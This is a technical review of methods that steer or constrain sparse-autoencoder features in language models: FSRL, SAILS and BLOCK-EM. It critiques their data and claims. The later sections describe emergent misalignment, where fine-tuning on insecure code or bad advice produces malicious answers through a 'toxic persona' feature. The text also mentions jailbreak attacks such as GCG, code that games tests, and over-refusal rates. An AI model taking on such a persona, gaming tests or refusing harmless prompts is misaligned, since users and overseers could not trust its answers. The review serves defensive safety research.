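The table compares several ways of training Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data. The full fine-tuning result comes from an earlier version of the paper, which used an adapter that could only raise features. Two of the adapters had no floor at zero and used a different SAE, with about 21 features active per token instead of 73.

| Model | Preference loss | Features steered per token | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
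|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | none | 53.2% | 55.8% |
| Full fine-tuning with SimPO | 2.19 | not applicable | 4.4% | 61.4% |
| Adapter that only raises features, no floor | 2.71 | 930 | 30.4% | 58.5% |
| Adapter with soft threshold, no floor | 2.60 | 360 | 44.1% | 56.2% |
| Final adapter | 2.58 | 95 | 7.1% | 56.1% |

The damage was even worse in the 9B model, where accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 75.7% to zero and the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Here too, a multiple-choice score stayed stable despite serious damage to open-ended writing, as the 2B model's score on TruthfulQA hardly changed.

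The adapter alone doesn't explain the drop in mathematics performance, because full fine-tuning did slightly more harm to the 2B model. But training on the preference data doesn't have to cause this drop. The soft-threshold adapter without a floor kept most of the model's mathematical ability, and its preference loss was only 0.02 higher than the final adapter's. The two adapters differed in both the SAE and the floor, so it is unclear which change caused the damage.

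Ferrao and colleagues prefer the final adapter because it is sparser and keeps feature strengths in the range the SAE was built for. The SAE used for the earlier adapters also had no published labels. An auditor comparing the two soft-threshold adapters would have found that the more badly damaged model had the shorter list of edits.

### Which features the adapter used

Ferrao and colleagues summarised tens of thousands of features by having a language model sort their labels into categories, at a cost of about $20. "Alignment" covered concepts such as ethics, honesty, refusal and planning. "Style" covered punctuation, lists, headings, code formatting, length and tone.

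The earlier version of the paper reported that steering shifted the mix of active features away from alignment and toward style. In relative terms, the share of style features was 2 to 4% higher than in the SAE's own readings, and the share of alignment features was 5 to 11% lower. Researchers have seen a similar shift after ordinary reinforcement learning.

This first audit is weak evidence because its adapter used the SAE without published labels, which Ferrao and colleagues describe as an oversight they discovered later. The labels in the audit therefore presumably belonged to features of another dictionary. Style features made up about 24% of the dictionary and 24 to 25% of the features active before steering, while alignment features made up about 17% and 17 to 18%. Labels attached to the wrong features would produce a similar match. The most strongly steered features had labels on topics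 such as programming syntax and seasonal factors in plants. Ferrao and colleagues took the lack of a theme as a sign that the adapter steered through many features, but mismatched labels would also explain it.

The final version uses an SAE with labels and adds a causal test. Ferrao and colleagues ablated the adapter's edits to each category of features and divided the resulting rise in preference loss by the number of features in the category. The rise per feature was about 37 times as large for style as for alignment in the 2B model and about 5 times as large in the 9B model.

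The language model's sorting was far from perfect. One of the researchers sorted a random sample of 300 labels for each category by hand, without seeing the model's answers. The table shows the agreement between the two as a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Model and category | MCC | Share of the language model's picks that the researcher confirmed | Share of the researcher's picks that the language model found |
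|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 0.45 | 55% | 53% |
| 2B, style | 0.76 | 93% | 73% |
| 9B, alignment | 0.55 | 53% | 71% |
| 9B, style | 0.46 | 82% | 34% |

Ferrao and colleagues estimate that sorting errors could reduce the two ratios to about 22 and 3. This estimate, which they call a worst case, assumes that wrongly sorted features contribute nothing to the loss. The ratios could fall further, because the adapter steers a few features orders of magnitude more often than most others. If several of those were in the wrong category, they could outweigh thousands of correctly sorted features. The MCC also measures only how the labels were sorted. The researcher and the language model read the same labels, which had no quality scores, so they could agree perfectly on how to sort a label that misdescribed its feature.

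The ratio may also be high because style features are already very active in the original 2B model, where they account for 46 to 53% of the total feature strength on three benchmarks. Edits to features that are often active may matter more, whatever those features represent. Comparing style features with other, equally active features would be a fairer test.

### Retraining without the style features

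Ferrao and colleagues also trained adapters that could not steer any style feature. If the unrestricted adapter had mainly been exploiting a preference for style, this restriction should have made the loss much harder to reduce. In the 2B model, the loss fell to 3.90 with the restriction and 2.58 without it. The restricted adapter still achieved 70% of the unrestricted adapter's reduction in loss, so style features helped a lot, but most of the improvement was possible without them.

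With style features masked, the 2B model's math score on GSM8K fell further, from 7.1% to 2.0%, while its TruthfulQA score rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The 9B model's GSM8K score recovered from zero to 18.6%, about a quarter of its original score, and its TruthfulQA score rose by 0.8 points.

They attribute this to the features being *entangled*, meaning that features labelled as style also take part in other computations. Style features account for about half of the 2B model's feature strength, so they argue that blocking these forces the adapter to use less suitable ones, which disrupts long calculations. In the 9B model, style features account for only 16 to 21%, so they regard them as extras that had overwhelmed the mathematics when amplified.

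The difference between the models may instead come from how the features were sorted. In the samples checked by hand, the language model put 25% of the 2B model's features in the style category but only 9% of the 9B model's. The style category therefore carries about twice as much strength as its size suggests in both models, which leaves little evidence that style features are more central to the smaller one. The language model also identified only a third of the 9B features that the researcher considered stylistic, so the masked 9B adapter could probably still use most of them.

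### "Legal proceedings" and missing spaces

Sample outputs from the 2B model show how much its writing had deteriorated. Asked about actors who started on Broadway, it began "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers" and continued with stray bold marks, underscores and characters from other scripts. The masked adapter's answers had normal spacing and were livelier than the original model's, but they still contained factual errors.

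The same five features topped the list of edits for three questions, about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music from the 1920s. Their labels referred to legal proceedings, the start of a document, mathematical notation, the structure of technical documents, and punctuation around speech. Ferrao and colleagues call this a "universal formatting mask". That description is reasonable once one has seen the outputs, but it would have been hard to predict from the labels. An auditor who read "legal proceedings and evidence terms" might have expected legal language in the answer, and nothing in the list suggests that the spaces would disappear.

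The strengths of these five edits ranged only from 0.22 to 0.51. This is no evidence that any one feature was pushed to an extreme, though some tokens may have received more if the figures are averages over a response. The trouble seems more likely to come from the combination of edits. Suppose 95 features each rise by 0.2 and their decoder directions have length 1. The total shift has a length of 1.9 if the directions are perpendicular, but 6.3 if each pair overlaps slightly, with a cosine of 0.1. In the second case, the edits add up mostly along a shared direction that none of the labels describes.

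A feature may also stop meaning what its label suggests when it is active in a context where it normally wouldn't be. A label for mathematical notation summarises passages in which the feature was naturally active alongside many other features that suited those passages. Adding that feature's direction to an answer about jazz produces a combination of features that the later layers may never have processed.

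Wedgwood and colleagues avoid some of this risk because DSPA edits only features that are already active. When they both raised and lowered features, quality dropped sharply at high strengths. It dropped much less when they only lowered features, which they attribute to the fact that a feature can't be lowered below zero but can be raised without limit.

### The missing penalty

Ferrao and colleagues also point to the lack of a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from the original ones. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard result for training with such a penalty. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, β is the strength of the penalty and π₀ is the original model, the best trained model satisfies

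π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ).

A response that was originally a million times less likely than another therefore needs 13.8β more reward to become equally likely. The original model would almost never leave out every space, so this penalty would strongly discourage such text. SimPO doesn't use π₀. The sparsity penalty on v is a poor substitute because it limits the size of the edit in feature space, where a small edit can still change the output a lot.

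The missing penalty can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO's developers used the same loss and dataset to train all the weights of a 9B Gemma model successfully. That model once ranked near the top of its size class on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' responses. They used a learning rate of 0.0000008, which limits drift by keeping each training step small. Ferrao and colleagues trained the 9B adapter at 0.00006, 75 times as high. The rates aren't directly comparable because they apply to different kinds of parameters, but the sparsity penalty may not have restrained the adapter enough.

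*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests one such restraint, which is to constrain the model's SAE features during preference training in place of a KL penalty. Adding either kind of restraint to FSRL would directly test the audit's conclusion. If the text stayed readable and the adapter still favoured style, the conclusion would be much stronger, because it would no longer depend on a broken model.

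### Does preference data really reward style?

Other work supports the general claim that preference data can reward presentation. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained small SAEs on the differences between paired responses and estimated how each feature affected the choice. Among users of LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The seven datasets they studied did not include UltraFeedback.

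DSPA did use UltraFeedback, and its audit suggests a different meaning of "style". Wedgwood and colleagues classified as structural only one of the 50 features that DSPA most tends to suppress and five of the 50 it would most tend to raise, compared with six in a random sample of 50. Most of the features in both DSPA sets were instead related to managing the flow of conversation. The two studies used different layers, SAEs and categories, and FSRL's style category includes some markers of tone, so the findings may partly overlap. Both studies found that presentation matters more than safety concepts in this dataset, but they differ on whether formatting is the important part.

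Bhalla and colleagues show that researchers can look for this kind of fault before training. They measured which groups of SAE features were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones in Dolci, a public preference dataset, and used the differences to predict the effects of training. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and measured how the activity of the same groups changed in the model's own responses. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes across the whole dataset, but 58% for particular kinds of prompt, perhaps because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

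Training on Dolci increased the use of bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues reduced this effect by leaving stylistic tokens out of training, or by subtracting a score for the unwanted style from the reward. Both methods returned the rates to near their earlier levels, generally without much loss of accuracy. So features can help developers diagnose and correct a preference dataset even if training doesn't act through those features. This approach avoids much of the damage seen in FSRL, but it doesn't give a complete list of what training changed.

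Two other methods also make their edits in feature space but restrict them more than FSRL does. *YaPO* (2026) learns sparse steering vectors from preference data for uses such as truthfulness and defence against jailbreaks, and reports that they are more stable than dense vectors. *Control Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy to choose which features to steer at each token and logs its choices. Both are easier to inspect than an adapter that changes 95 features at once, though a fixed vector has the limited capacity that made fixed steering so weak on UltraFeedback.

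The FSRL results don't show what the adapter would do if it were trained for safety. A question about Broadway actors provides little training signal for changing features for honesty or refusal, so low use of alignment features on UltraFeedback is not surprising. The choice of dataset could even reverse the direction of the edits. Movva and colleagues found that going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, while refusing a request lowered it by 31 points on LMArena. An adapter could therefore learn to strengthen refusal if trained on HH-RLHF and to weaken it if trained on LMArena.

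## Safety adapters that start from feature directions

FSRL learned from general preference data, of which refusals were only a small part. SAILS, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains for safety directly. Its data includes 11,532 conversations in which people tried and failed to get harmful answers from a model, plus 2,883 ordinary instructions to help the model keep its general abilities. The adapter is standard LoRA except that it is initialized from SAE features. By the paper's measures, SAILS makes models much safer than standard LoRA does, but the finished adapter seems to retain little of what the feature labels describe.

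### From thousands of features to 16 columns

SAILS scores each SAE feature by

Δ = | average strength on safe responses − average strength on unsafe responses |.

It collects the decoder directions of the highest-scoring features. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on along which this collection varies most. Wang and colleagues keep enough of them to cover 80% of the variance, which they say takes about 16, and start LoRA's output matrix at

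B = 0.1 × [u₁ u₂ … u₁₆].

The input matrix A starts with random values. The adapters modify the attention output matrix in four layers of Gemma-2-2B and in five layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Because B isn't zero, the adapter changes the model before training begins. This initial change doesn't favour safety, since a random A is equally likely to push an activation in either direction along u₁. B's initial value matters because the training signal for A passes through B, so training first adjusts when the adapter writes along the chosen directions.

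PCA ignores how strongly each feature was tied to safety. Suppose SAILS selected all three features of the toy dictionary. After standard PCA subtracts the average direction, one component, (0.69, −0.73), covers 95% of the variance, so the 80% rule discards the other. The component it keeps contrasts "medicine" with "numbered lists" and is about 80° away from "dangerous request", the only feature related to safety. Three features are an extreme case, but even in a large dictionary, a refusal feature whose direction differs from the others will have little influence on the main components.

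The published settings for SAILS give a "top feature percentage" of 30%. The Gemma dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer, so if the percentage refers to the whole dictionary, SAILS keeps about 4,900 features per layer. In Gemma-2-2B, it would then compress those 4,900 directions, which lie in a 2,304-dimensional space, into 16.

This is hard to reconcile with the 80% rule. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the variance of decoder directions at layer 12 of the same model falls roughly as k^−0.47 along the k-th component, over the first 100 components. At that rate, the first 16 components account for about a third of the variance in the first 100 and a smaller share of the total. Either SAILS selects far fewer features than the setting suggests, or the features it selects have unusually similar directions, or the 16 columns cover much less than 80%.

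### What the theorems establish

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that SAEs are better than raw activations for finding safety directions. Let S be the space spanned by the true directions of r safety concepts, and let Ŝ be a method's estimate of it. The error is ‖P_Ŝ − P_S‖, where P_Ŝ and P_S are the matrices that project onto Ŝ and S, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The raw-activation method subtracts the average activation on unsafe responses from the average on safe ones to get a single vector. Its error, which the paper calls irreducible, is exactly √(r − 1), or 3.87 for r = 16.

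The proof relies only on counting dimensions. The estimate has one dimension, S has r, and they share one, so the squared error is 1 + r − 2 = r − 1. Any single vector inside S has the same error, even the decoder direction of a perfect safety feature. The result does not depend on superposition. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies only to a method that keeps one vector.

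An alternative method could obtain several vectors by computing a separate difference for each kind of harmful request, such as weapons, drugs or fraud. The theorem assumes that only safety concepts differ on average between safe and unsafe responses. If that held for each kind of request, r kinds with independent differences would recover S exactly, without an SAE. In practice the assumption would fail, because answers that explain how to make drugs mention more chemistry than refusals do. SAILS would have the same problem, since its Δ would be large for chemistry features.

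For the SAE method, the theorem gives the bound

error ≤ 2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν).

Here ν is the largest distance between a decoder direction and the true direction of its concept, and σ₀ measures how independent the true directions are. If the true directions have length 1, σ₀ is at most 1. In the best case, where σ₀ = 1, and with r = 16, the bound falls below 3.87 only if ν is less than 0.165, so every decoder direction must be within about 9.5° of its true direction. Nobody can check this because the true directions are unknown.

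The theorem also describes a cleaner procedure than the one Wang and colleagues ran. It assumes that the method selects exactly the r safety features and uses the space they span. Wang and colleagues used about 4,900 directions, which would almost certainly span all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. By the theorem's measure, an estimate that includes all these dimensions has an error of √(2,304 − 16) ≈ 47.8. PCA then reduces the space to 16 dimensions, but the theorem doesn't cover PCA.

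### Higher safety scores, with problems in the tests

In the table, a response counts as safe if a language model judge rated it 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). HEx-PHI is a separate set of 330 harmful instructions, with responses scored on the same scale. GCG is an attack that automatically searches for text that makes a model comply. The last column averages accuracy on several multiple-choice tests. The instruction-tuned models are the developers' own versions, trained with RLHF.

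| Model | Version | Safe responses | HEx-PHI harm score | GCG success | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 52.8% | 3.63 | 32.6% | 0.431 |
| | LoRA | 87.6% | 1.46 | 24.7% | 0.362 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 89.2% | 1.39 | 21.6% | 0.321 |
| | SAILS | 96.8% | 1.08 | 15.7% | 0.366 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 94.6% | 1.02 | 15.1% | 0.495 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 57.6% | 3.95 | 34.0% | 0.411 |
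| | LoRA | 92.4% | 1.54 | 20.3% | 0.350 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 92.2% | 1.24 | 19.7% | 0.313 |
| | SAILS | 99.6% | 1.01 | 13.1% | 0.404 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 98.2% | 1.00 | 13.0% | 0.570 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 62.0% | 4.09 | 31.1% | 0.674 |
| | LoRA | 92.0% | 1.27 | 20.9% | 0.652 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 92.8% | 1.16 | 19.2% | 0.339 |
| | SAILS | 99.2% | 1.03 | 14.0% | 0.670 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 97.8% | 1.16 | 14.7% | 0.685 |

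SAILS beat LoRA and full fine-tuning on every safety measure for all three models. Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes about two GPU-hours for the 9B model, compared with 50 to 200 for RLHF. Their estimate excludes the roughly 1,000 hours already spent training the SAE.

The general-ability scores for the Gemma models are much less informative. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on these models, gives results on the same tests that average about 0.71 for the 2B model and 0.81 for the 9B model. In the table, the original models score 0.431 and 0.411, so the larger model does worse than the smaller one. Random guessing would score about 0.35, which leaves almost no room to detect damage. The Llama scores look more plausible, and SAILS lost almost nothing there. But full fine-tuning is a weak baseline, because it brought Llama down to 0.339, about the level of guessing.

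A model can also get a low harm score without refusing sensibly. The paper prints five answers from a SAILS model as examples of safe behaviour, but only one is a clear refusal. Asked how to smuggle drugs, the model replied, "Who is your favorite superhero?" and then apologised for not understanding. Its answer to a request for racist jokes began, "They're just an excuse for a reason." Wang and colleagues classify such replies as deflection or requests for clarification, but in a separate steering test they warn that incoherent text can score low on toxicity without being safe. The same caution should apply to the main results. They also report agreement among five judge models, but this doesn't resolve the problem because the scale all five used has no score for nonsense.

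XSTest provides better evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though Wang and colleagues ran it only on Gemma-2-2B. LoRA raised refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 50.0%, while SAILS lowered them to 23.6%. The SAILS model also refused 93.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 87.0% for the LoRA model. A model that only produced more nonsense would be unlikely to improve on both measures, unless its nonsense differed between harmful and harmless prompts.

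Some of the paper's other figures can't be right. In a test of different LoRA ranks, the rank-4 adapter gave safe responses 91.5% of the time and responses with the worst score 11.2% of the time, which adds up to more than 100%. The rank-8 figures have the same problem. At rank 32, 6.6% of responses had a score of 5, which alone would put the average above 1.26, but the reported average is 1.18. These errors leave little support for the claim that 16 is the right number of directions, though they don't directly affect the main comparison.

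### Does the gain come from safety features?

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the meaning of the starting directions. They compare SAILS with PiSSA and O-LoRA, which also start LoRA from structured directions but derive them from the model's existing weights. On Gemma-2-2B, PiSSA and O-LoRA reached 90.2% and 91.0% safe responses, compared with 96.8% for SAILS. So a structured start isn't enough by itself, but decoder directions could be a good starting point whether or not they relate to safety.

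One of the paper's own tests suggests that SAILS does not work by locating safety features. Wang and colleagues found that safe and unsafe responses are hardly distinguishable by their features in layers 0 to 6 of Gemma-2-2B and almost completely separate in layers 15 to 23. If SAILS depended on locating those features, an adapter at layer 15 should do much better than one at layer 5, but either adapter alone produced 95.4% safe responses.

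The most useful missing control is an adapter that starts from the decoder directions of a random 30% of features. The random and selected sets would each contain thousands of features, so their main components might be nearly the same.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, ran similar controls on directions taken from weight changes. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update along the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights. These directions preserved more of the mathematical improvement than random ones did, but also more of the harmfulness. They were directions in which any training had a large effect, rather than directions specific to safety.

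If the same is true of SAILS, its starting point should help train a model on any task, including giving harmful answers, which would be easy to test. Ponkshe and colleagues also argue that safety isn't linearly separable, because harmful and harmless prompts produce activations that span overlapping spaces. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since two groups of points can span the same plane and still lie on opposite sides of a line.

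### What the columns tell an auditor

Wang and colleagues list five safety-related features with their labels, including "Moral judgments and ethical considerations" and "Data privacy and user consent". The features come from layers 1, 4, 12, 16 and 18. SAILS trains adapters at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 in the 2B model and at layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 in the larger models, so none of the five features comes from a layer with an adapter. The conference version has the same list as the preprint and doesn't report how many of the selected features have safety-related labels.

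Even if an auditor had a full list of labels for the right layers, each column would still blend up to about 4,900 directions in the Gemma models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 32,768 features per layer for the Llama dictionaries, so the same percentage would be about 9,800 directions. Because Δ is an absolute value, the columns also blend features that are stronger in unsafe responses with features that are stronger in safe ones, without showing which are which.

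Wang and colleagues tested for causal effects by multiplying the strengths of 50 safety-related features at layer 15 of the original 2B model. Raising them to 2.5 times their normal strength lowered a toxicity score on harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28, which suggests that these features influence toxicity. But they are about 1% of the 4,900 features, and the test didn't involve the blended columns. Steering along u₁ to u₁₆ one at a time would reveal more about the adapter.

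In the Gemma models, an auditor would also have to correct for a normalization step before comparing B's columns with feature directions in the residual stream. *Gemma 2* describes this step, which multiplies each coordinate of the attention layer's output by its own learned factor before the output reaches the residual stream. If the factors for two coordinates were 2 and 1, a column pointing along (0.6, 0.8) would reach the residual stream pointing along (1.2, 0.8), rotated by 19°.

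### How far training moves B

The blend describes B's columns only before training. The table shows the angle between the space the columns spanned then and the space they spanned after training. Two unrelated 16-dimensional spaces in a model of this size would be more than 80° apart. The figure in brackets is the share of a column's squared length that lies outside the starting space if the column has turned by the given angle.

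| Model | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.76° (43%) | 10.19° (3%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.67° (65%) | 13.42° (5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.15° (49%) | 11.04° (4%) |

All the SAILS results in the main table come from adapters without the penalty. In the safest model, the 9B, a typical column therefore ended up mostly outside the space built from features. Wang and colleagues call this movement beneficial refinement, but acknowledge that it limits how strictly anyone can interpret the final directions.

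The penalty appears to solve this with little loss of safety. On Gemma-2-2B, it lowered the share of safe responses from 96.8% to 95.2%, which was still higher than for any other adapter in the comparison. Every safe rate in the main results is a multiple of 0.2%, as it would be if the judge had scored 500 responses. The drop would then be only eight responses, which could easily be chance. The version with the penalty looks clearly better for an auditor.

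One reason to doubt the figures for that version is that each angle with the penalty is exactly a quarter of the angle without it, to the last printed digit, for all three models. The three Grassmann distances, another measure of the same movement, show the same exact ratio. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The other is the penalty's formula, which averages

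‖P_orth h‖²

over the adapted layers. P_orth keeps the part of a vector outside the 16-dimensional starting space, and h is the model's whole activation, not the adapter's contribution to it. Suppose the starting space is the first axis of the toy example and the activation is (4, 1). The penalty is 1, and the adapter can remove it by adding (0, −1), which lies entirely outside the starting space. The formula as printed therefore rewards the movement it is supposed to prevent. It would also push the model to erase most of the activation, since nearly everything the model represents lies outside any particular 16 of 2,304 dimensions.

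Wang and colleagues may have used a different formula in their code, such as ‖P_orth BAx‖², which would penalise only what the adapter adds. They don't report the weight they gave the penalty. They also don't report the simplest alternative, which is to fix B at its starting value and train only A, so that the adapter's output stays in the starting space by construction.

Fixing B would probably hurt performance more than the penalty seems to. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024), fixing B and training A worked less well than the reverse, because a fixed B limits what the adapter can write. Wang and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to build safety directions into B, but it is also a reason to expect training to move B away from those directions.

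### Nothing ties the trigger to features

For an input x, the product Ax is a list of 16 numbers that set how far, and in which direction, the adapter pushes along each column of B. These numbers determine whether a prompt about explosives triggers a refusal, and whether a prompt about killing a Python process does too. SAILS never connects A to features, and a diagram in the paper labels A the "uninterpretable component".

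Zhu and colleagues found that A may depend more on chance than on the task. They trained several adapters on the same task from different random starting points. The B matrices came out similar, but the A matrices mostly reflected their starting points. A random, untrained A did nearly as well as a trained one. They attribute this to inputs often varying in only a few directions, which lets B compensate for almost any A.

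That compensation works only for inputs like those in the training data. If every training input has a second coordinate of zero, A = (1, 0) and A = (1, 5) give the same result on all of them, so training does not favor either. On a new input (0, 1), the first gives 0 and the second gives 5. Two safety adapters with the same output directions could therefore behave identically in training but differ on a jailbreak because of a random seed.

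SAILS leaves A unexplained, but it should be possible to describe A through features as well. The matrix that SAILS adapts takes the combined output of the attention heads as input, and *Gemma Scope* includes SAEs trained on those activations. A developer could restrict each row of A to a few features from these SAEs, so that an auditor could see labels for what triggers the adapter as well as for what it writes. The labels would still need testing, and the restriction might reduce safety scores.

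## Blocking features linked to misalignment during fine-tuning

SAILS starts an adapter from chosen feature directions and then lets training move it elsewhere. BLOCK-EM, the method of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, instead picks 20 features that training must not push towards misalignment and leaves everything else free. This prevents most emergent misalignment in short training runs, but the misalignment returns with longer training. The experiments on how it returns offer rare evidence of what happens during training when a list of features is incomplete.

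### From bad advice to a bad character

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented similar code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

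In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to look for the cause. They first showed that training on incorrect advice about health, law, money or car maintenance has the same effect as training on insecure code. They then compared the average strength of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after such training, using 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ran steering tests on the 1,000 features that had risen most and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

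The strongest of the ten, a "toxic persona" feature, is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The OpenAI team's explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the loss. But the character also has habits outside finance or medicine, which appear when someone asks about other subjects.

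Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Turning up one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They also found that the features whose strength changed most during fine-tuning were not the most effective for steering. A list of the largest changes would therefore be a poor guide to what caused the behaviour.

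### Selecting and penalising 20 features

BLOCK-EM tests whether features cause misalignment before blocking them. In the main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They applied an SAE with about 131,000 features to the output of layer 20 of 32.

They began with the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most, measured on the OpenAI team's 44 prompts. They then steered with each feature in both directions. A useful feature should *induce* misalignment when they push the original model the way fine-tuning had moved that feature, and *repair* the fine-tuned model when they push it back. About 40 features from each group went on to a calibration step, which varied the steering strength and kept the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The score for each feature was

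(misalignment induced in the original model) + (misalignment removed from the fine-tuned model).

A feature that makes 15% of the original model's answers misaligned and lowers the fine-tuned model's rate from 40% to 30% would score 25 points. For the main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose features with a slight variant of this rule, which required both effects but ranked features only by how much they reduced the fine-tuned model's misalignment. They saw no meaningful difference between the two rules. Without the limit on incoherence, a feature could score well by ruining the text, because a broken model gives few misaligned answers.

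This procedure does not use feature labels, so an auditor gets no description of what each feature represents. But it does provide direct evidence of how each feature affects behaviour, which the labels in FSRL and SAILS did not.

Training then adds the one-sided penalty, λ × ReLU(rise above the original model)², for each selected feature that rises with misalignment. For selected features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed so that the penalty applies to decreases. If a feature that rises with misalignment increases by 0.04 on every token, the squared rise is 0.0016, which adds 1.6 to the loss when λ is 1,000 and 160 when λ is 100,000. A rise of this size is realistic, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave extra attention to features with an average shift of at least 0.042.

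### Results after one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on 29 prompts that they had not used for selection, with two language models as judges. The original model gave no misaligned answers. After one epoch (one pass through the training data) without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 21% at λ = 1,000, with hardly any incoherent answers, and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000. At the higher setting, 12% of answers were incoherent, which includes absurd and off-topic answers. Even if all of these would otherwise have been misaligned, the rate would be 14.8%, so incoherence can't account for most of the drop.

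This test is demanding because the model was supposed to keep giving bad financial advice. Fine-tuning trains the model to give bad advice on one subject, while the penalty discourages it from adopting a character who would give bad advice on every subject. At λ = 1,000, the model gave bad financial advice about as often as it did without the penalty.

The penalty is computed from layer 20's activations, so it can't influence how layers 21 to 32 change. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those later layers, misalignment dropped from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its starting level. Much of the incoherence in the first experiment may therefore have come from later layers adapting to a constrained input.

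Blocking the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six domains at λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and success at the narrow task fell by about 4% in relative terms. This transfer matters because BLOCK-EM requires a misaligned model to select features. Without it, developers would have to see each kind of failure before they could block it.

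A larger set of 42 features appears to have done better still, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The reduction is 97.7% in one place and 95.1% in another, and the *increase* in success at the narrow task is given as 40% or 25%. The basic result also held in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with new features selected for each.

### Other ways to prevent the same failure

The paper compares BLOCK-EM with several alternatives that don't use a list of penalised features. One of them, KL regularisation, penalises every change in the model's outputs, including the one the developer wants. Across the six domains, BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than KL regularisation for the same success at the narrow task. It also outperformed inoculation prompting, preventative steering and steering the finished model.

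*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts so that they ask for the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs. If the prompt requests such code, writing it is no longer a sign of general dishonesty, so training on it is less likely to make the model dishonest in general. In four settings, this method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the wanted skills.

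*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but reports that restoring or paraphrasing the training prompt at test time brings the misalignment back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more broadly that common defences can leave misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain cues. BLOCK-EM should be tested the same way, using prompts that resemble the financial training data but ask about something else.

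*Preventative steering* adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose a model starts at 1 along a "bad character" direction and training pushes it towards 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the model is already at 3, so training doesn't need to shift it, and it returns to 1 when the steering stops. If the developer instead subtracts 2, the model is at -1, so training has to shift it by 4, and it ends up at 5 when the steering stops.

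Something like this second case does seem to happen. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misalignment direction. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model. Steering along random directions did not increase it. BLOCK-EM avoids this problem because its penalty is part of the loss, so the weights can't compensate by raising a penalised feature without increasing the penalty.

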